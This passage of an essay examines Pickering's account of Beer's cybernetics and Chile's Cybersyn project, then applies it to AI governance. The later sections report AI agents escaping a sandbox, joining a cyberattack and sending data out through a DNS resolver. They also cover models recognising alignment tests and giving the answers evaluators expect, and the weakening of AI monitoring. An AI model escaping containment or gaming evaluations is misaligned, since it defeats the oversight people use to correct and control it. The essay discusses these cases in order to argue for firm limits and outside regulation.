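Cybersyn's record on worker participation is poor. CORFO's engineers were told to build their factory models together with workers' committees. But they often talked down to the workers or went straight to the managers, and Medina concludes that most workers never knew the system existed. One exception was MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances, where the manager said that employees used the production figures to work out collective bonuses. The factory dropped the project when he left. One engineer wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he hadn't met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. Managers accepted the work as long as it helped them with traditional management.

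Beer saw the problem and tried to counter it. He wanted workers to design the models and to use the operations room, where large buttons replaced keyboards. But he explained the buttons as a way to eliminate "the girl" between the men and the machinery, so his idea of a worker excluded typists. He also planned to put meters in a sample of homes so that viewers could signal their pleasure or displeasure with political speeches on television, though they would not have been able to choose the subjects of the speeches.

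The October strike left the government on the defensive. Flores became economics minister and came to doubt that technology could do much about inflation, hoarding or the threat of a coup. The models tracked production, but the crisis increasingly involved other problems. During a second truckers' strike in August 1973, the telexes again showed which roads were open, but they could not prevent attacks on the trucks, and by mid-August 20 people had died. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died that day. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, gave up, and dismantled the operations room. Medina (2011), in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, treats Cybersyn as a vision that nobody fully carried out, so the coup stopped a test that had barely begun.

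### Who could say no?

Pickering does discuss politics. Chapter 6 of his book has sections called "The Politics of the VSM", "The Political Critique of Cybernetics" and "On Goals". But it spends only about five pages on Cybersyn before turning to the politics of Beer's Viable System Model (VSM). He strikes a similar balance in an earlier essay on Beer, where he aims to show that all Beer's projects worked out a single cybernetic vision, and pursues Beer's politics "briefly". Chile therefore becomes one more illustration of that vision, and the land reforms, party quotas and lack of dollars get less weight than they had for people there.

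His view of how far Cybersyn got has also changed. In 2010 he said it "went a long way" before the coup. In 2021 he said that in practice it "hardly got started", and in 2022 he added that, as far as he knew, nobody in Chile had fully implemented the recursive levels. The later view fits Medina's evidence better, because the telex network worked but Chile never tried the symmetrical organization that interests Pickering.

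When news of the project reached Britain in early 1973, critics called it a centralized system for controlling people. Pickering says that in a way both they and Beer were right. Beer took a warning from a struggling plant as a cry for help, while a different manager might take it as a reason to punish someone. Pickering then says he would like to remember Beer's version. Here he does neglect the politics, because he sees that the same system allows both responses but doesn't ask what would lead to one or the other.

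A homeostat can "veto" its neighbours because its current physically disturbs them. People in an organization need some other way to make a refusal count. The truck owners could refuse because they had the trucks, and the United States because it had influence over credit. Workers who occupied a factory could also refuse, at least for a time. None of them got this power from Beer's diagram. The workers' committees had a place in the diagram, but the engineers bypassed them. In Fifth Estate's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, an anarchist reviewer of Medina's book called the promised autonomy a "sleight-of-hand trick", because people could do as they liked only if the state could easily neutralize what they did. That is too harsh on Beer's intentions, but he gave workers little protection against a manager who ignored them.

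The same gap appears in Beer's later method for group decisions, syntegration. Each participant takes one of the thirty edges of an imaginary icosahedron. Those whose edges meet at a corner hold a discussion, then each takes the arguments to the corner at the other end of their edge. They repeat this over several days. Beer considered it perfect democracy, and Pickering says "it is hard to argue against that". An obvious objection is that somebody has to choose the thirty people, pay for their time and decide whether to act on what they say.

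Pickering calls the VSM "a kind of sub-politics", a practical way of organizing people that serves neither capitalism nor socialism in particular. He thinks that if an organization used it properly, its members would have to find out what the organization was for, and this would undercut capitalism from below. But the owners might well disagree with what the members found. In Chile the government had already decided that factories were for winning the "battle of production", and it appointed the managers at level 5.

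Beer was clearer about this than Pickering is. He said that cybernetics should not develop an ideology of its own but should "attest to one", and he warned that if others took his invention apart, the tools could become "instruments of oppression". Opposition politicians wrote to congratulate him on the design, leaving out the workers' participation, and in 1973 the governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. According to *Transitional programme*, he came to ask "in what sense can a lower level of recursion become socialist" if the highest level of society is capitalist. He thought state ownership was not enough, because whoever ran the larger system could still use the power of capital to oppress people. In Chile the larger system extended beyond the state. Beer had described the nation as one viable system embedded in a world of others, and Allende's government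 could not overrule its lenders.

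## What would his view mean for governing AI and other complex technologies?

In 2021, Davenport asked Pickering about AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that learned by trial and error. Pickering wasn't bothered that nobody could read its reasoning. He said all knowledge develops in a "black box way". He objected to AI's picture of the mind. The basic function of a neural network is to recognize patterns, but people, he said, "don't walk around just pointing to things and saying 'cat,' 'dog.'" He thought that mainstream AI reinforces "a very thin model of people as disembodied knowers" and that modernity depends on this model.

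The complaint about pattern recognition is out of date. AI systems now work as agents that run programs, search the web and change course when something fails, so they look more like Ashby's "acting machine" than like a device for labelling images. Even at the time, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) pointed out in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, treats intelligence as something learned by coping with one's surroundings. Pickering's point about people may still hold. For example, a hospital manager who thinks a nurse's job consists of knowing things will be too quick to replace the nurse.

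None of this is a policy for AI, and Pickering's 2025 essay on the environment doesn't mention AI. Anyone who wants a policy has to infer it from what he says about rivers and organizations.

### Working rules for a system that keeps changing

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, draw directly on Pickering and Beer, and on fifteen years of machine learning projects for governments. They open with a prosecutor's office that uses a model to score which cases to take first. The score changes which witnesses the staff interview and which evidence they analyse, so the model alters the cases whose outcomes it predicts. De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that the office should judge the model by its effects, compared with those of whatever the office did before. In one project they describe, a model for reducing pretrial detention counted as a success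 because it led to a smaller and more equitable jail population than the court's existing rule did. They also conclude that governance "cannot be a one-time certification", because an audit before launch examines a changing system at only one moment.

Pickering's view suggests that such an office should start in one district, where mistakes would do less harm, and watch the model as closely after launch as before. De Unánue and Sobrino add that developers should test a model on cases that came later than the ones it was trained on. Shuffling old and new cases together hides how quickly the model goes out of date.

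The office should also treat its plan as "continuously aborting", an idea Pickering takes from Beer's 1969 paper *The Aborting Corporate Plan*. It would write down beforehand which results would end the scheme, who checks for them and who can stop it. The skipped floods at Glen Canyon suggest that the office's permission to use the model should also expire unless somebody renews it, because an office that has paid for its software will tend to carry on by default.

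A cautious engineer with no interest in cybernetics might recommend most of this, but Pickering adds a reason never to stop monitoring. He quotes Kai Lee, a pioneer of adaptive management, who wrote that "Surprise is unexceptional". A regulator who instead expects knowledge to catch up with the technology will eventually plan to stop monitoring it.

But watching the results can mislead. Suppose the model scores a certain kind of case as hopeless. The prosecutors leave those cases alone, the cases collapse, and the score looks correct. Researchers call a model performatively stable when its predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them, and De Unánue and Sobrino use this idea to explain how to evaluate a model that changes its own target. They combine it with continuing oversight, which matters more because a stable result can be a bad one. To find out whether it is, the office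 would have to pursue some of the "hopeless" cases anyway.

It is less clear who should decide what the model is for. De Unánue and Sobrino give this choice to "the stakeholder", in the singular, and say that data scientists should only set out the options. But the prosecutor, the victim and the defendant all have a stake in a case, and they want different things.

Dobbe and colleagues, who draw on Pask and Wiener, are more helpful because they separate two problems that developers tend to conflate. Sometimes the system hasn't yet learned an existing standard, and more data may help. In other cases people haven't agreed on a standard, and no amount of data will supply one. Dobbe and colleagues then want the people affected to have channels for dissent, which they treat as feedback that the design needs to change. The reasoning resembles the case for letting a patient object to a doctor, and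 it has the same gap, since a developer in a hurry can collect the objections and launch anyway. The workers' committees in Chile also had a channel, but only on paper. For dissent to count, somebody outside the development team needs the power to delay or stop the system.

### What trial and error needs

These rules rely on trial and error, which is impractical for some systems. Suppose a machine has 1,000 switches, each with an even chance of being right whenever someone resets it at random. If the machine does nothing until all 1,000 are right at once, its operator will need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials on average, a number with 302 digits. If each switch has a light that comes on when it is right, the operator can reset the first switch until its light comes on, then leave it and move on to the next. That takes an average of two tries per switch, or about 2,000 in all.

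Most real systems fall in between. If the switches came in 100 groups of ten, and a light came on only when all ten in a group were right, each group would take about 1,024 tries and the whole machine about 102,000. With 20 groups of fifty, the total would be about 2 × 10¹⁶. So people need parts they can adjust more or less separately and successes that stay in place while they work on the rest, both of which large groups of Ashby's homeostats lacked.

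The operator also has to survive the mistakes. If each of the 2,000 trials had a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the machine, the operator would have only about a 14% chance of finishing. If the risk per trial were one in 100,000, the chance of finishing would be 98%. Pickering's own essay gives some reason to worry about this. He takes the idea of "falling height" from the railway historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch, who held that the more powerful a technology is, the greater the wreckage when it fails. If that is right, it counts against experimenting with powerful technologies as well as against trusting our control of them.

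DDT might well have passed a small trial, because spraying one field would have killed the insects and done little to a region's songbirds. The wider damage came from spraying on a large scale. Gene drives, which push a genetic change through a wild population, pose a different problem because even a small release may spread. Trial and error suits a hospital's rules for prescribing antibiotics much better. Doctors can change the rules on one ward, compare the results and reverse the change, although resistance may take longer to appear than the trial lasts.

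### How AI measures up

The prosecutor's model meets these conditions fairly well. The office can return to its old rule, though a victim whose case collapsed in the meantime may not be able to revive it. De Unánue and Sobrino limit their argument to models like this one, which support decisions in institutions.

The most capable general models are harder to adjust piece by piece. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (September 2026), the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli warned that testing AI agents one at a time cannot always predict how they will behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, added that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause.

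OpenAI has also had to adapt to surprises. In July 2026, thousands of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and on 18 August announced tighter security and monitoring. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that another agent got out on 20 September. The agent used a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical ones that computers use, to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and stopped its most capable models again.

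The second pause lasted until 1 October. Reuters's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that the company's strongest models now continually test the containment and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

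This fits Pickering's description of a dance of agency. OpenAI acted, its models did something unexpected, and it adjusted, twice. But both times it contained the models more tightly, whereas engineers on the Colorado and the Rhine had loosened their control of the rivers in places. So responding to what a system does can lead people to control it more. Cybernetic thinking allows for this. Dobbe and colleagues approvingly quote a systems engineering argument that safety emerges from how people and machines interact, which makes it "a control problem" that engineers handle by enforcing limits on those interactions.

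### When the system recognizes the test

Learning from trials also assumes that a system will later behave much as it did in the trial. The Colorado moves its sand the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but AI models often recognize tests. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK government test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as intended. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers their evaluators expect. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, but evaluators can't easily find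 out whether it does, because any check they run is another test.

Evaluators can influence the results even when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, treats evaluation as an intervention rather than neutral observation, which is close to Pickering's view of scientific apparatus. In one of her examples, Google's LaMDA model gave different answers to nearly the same question about family, depending on whether the wording was "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson recommends looking at the spread of answers instead of relying on a single score. That should help with accidents of wording, but it will help less when a model recognizes every version as a test.

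Developers can respond by watching models in real use, which Pickering's approach would emphasize anyway. They commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Mistakes in real use also affect real people. Developers therefore have to choose between closed trials, which are safer but may mislead them, and open trials, which are more informative but can do more harm.

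### What Pickering could reply

Pickering has a good reply to the OpenAI example, because fixed controls failed there too. The August safeguards had been public for 33 days when an agent got round them. A regulator who had certified the sandbox in August would have approved the gap as well. He could also point to the Mississippi, where, he writes, the US Army Corps of Engineers' attempts to contain the river seem to have made flooding worse. The comparison is limited, because levees can raise flood levels by narrowing the river, while a sandbox doesn't obviously make the agents inside it more dangerous. Still, it is a fair warning against assuming that the next fixed control will hold.

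Pickering also never asked engineers to abandon enframing. In the 2025 essay he says that dams are "pretty easy to calculate", and he offers poiesis for "wicked problems", which scientists and engineers can't solve by calculation. By that distinction, building a sandbox would be ordinary engineering, while deciding how courts or schools should use AI would be a wicked problem. The DNS resolver makes the distinction seem less clear, because OpenAI's engineers presumably thought they could calculate which connections were open, yet they missed one.

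The most defensible policy based on Pickering's view would set firm limits to prevent irreversible mistakes, allow trials within those limits, and pay people to keep trying to break the limits. Following Pickering, developers would expect the limits to fail sometimes and would prepare a way to stop and repair the system in advance. This policy involves much more control than his talk of letting go suggests, but it is consistent with what he says about keeping some enframing.

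Pickering's view leaves open who sets the limits. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop training and when to start again. In late September it also held back a new model that had fallen short in safety tests. Barez welcomed this in the Science Media Centre's collection but said such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. In the same collection, Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI for health at Sheffield, called for "clear regulation, led by governments and not by AI companies". A regulator that could halt training would impose its own plan on the developers, which is enframing in Pickering's sense, but it might also be the only party able to make them adapt to anyone else.
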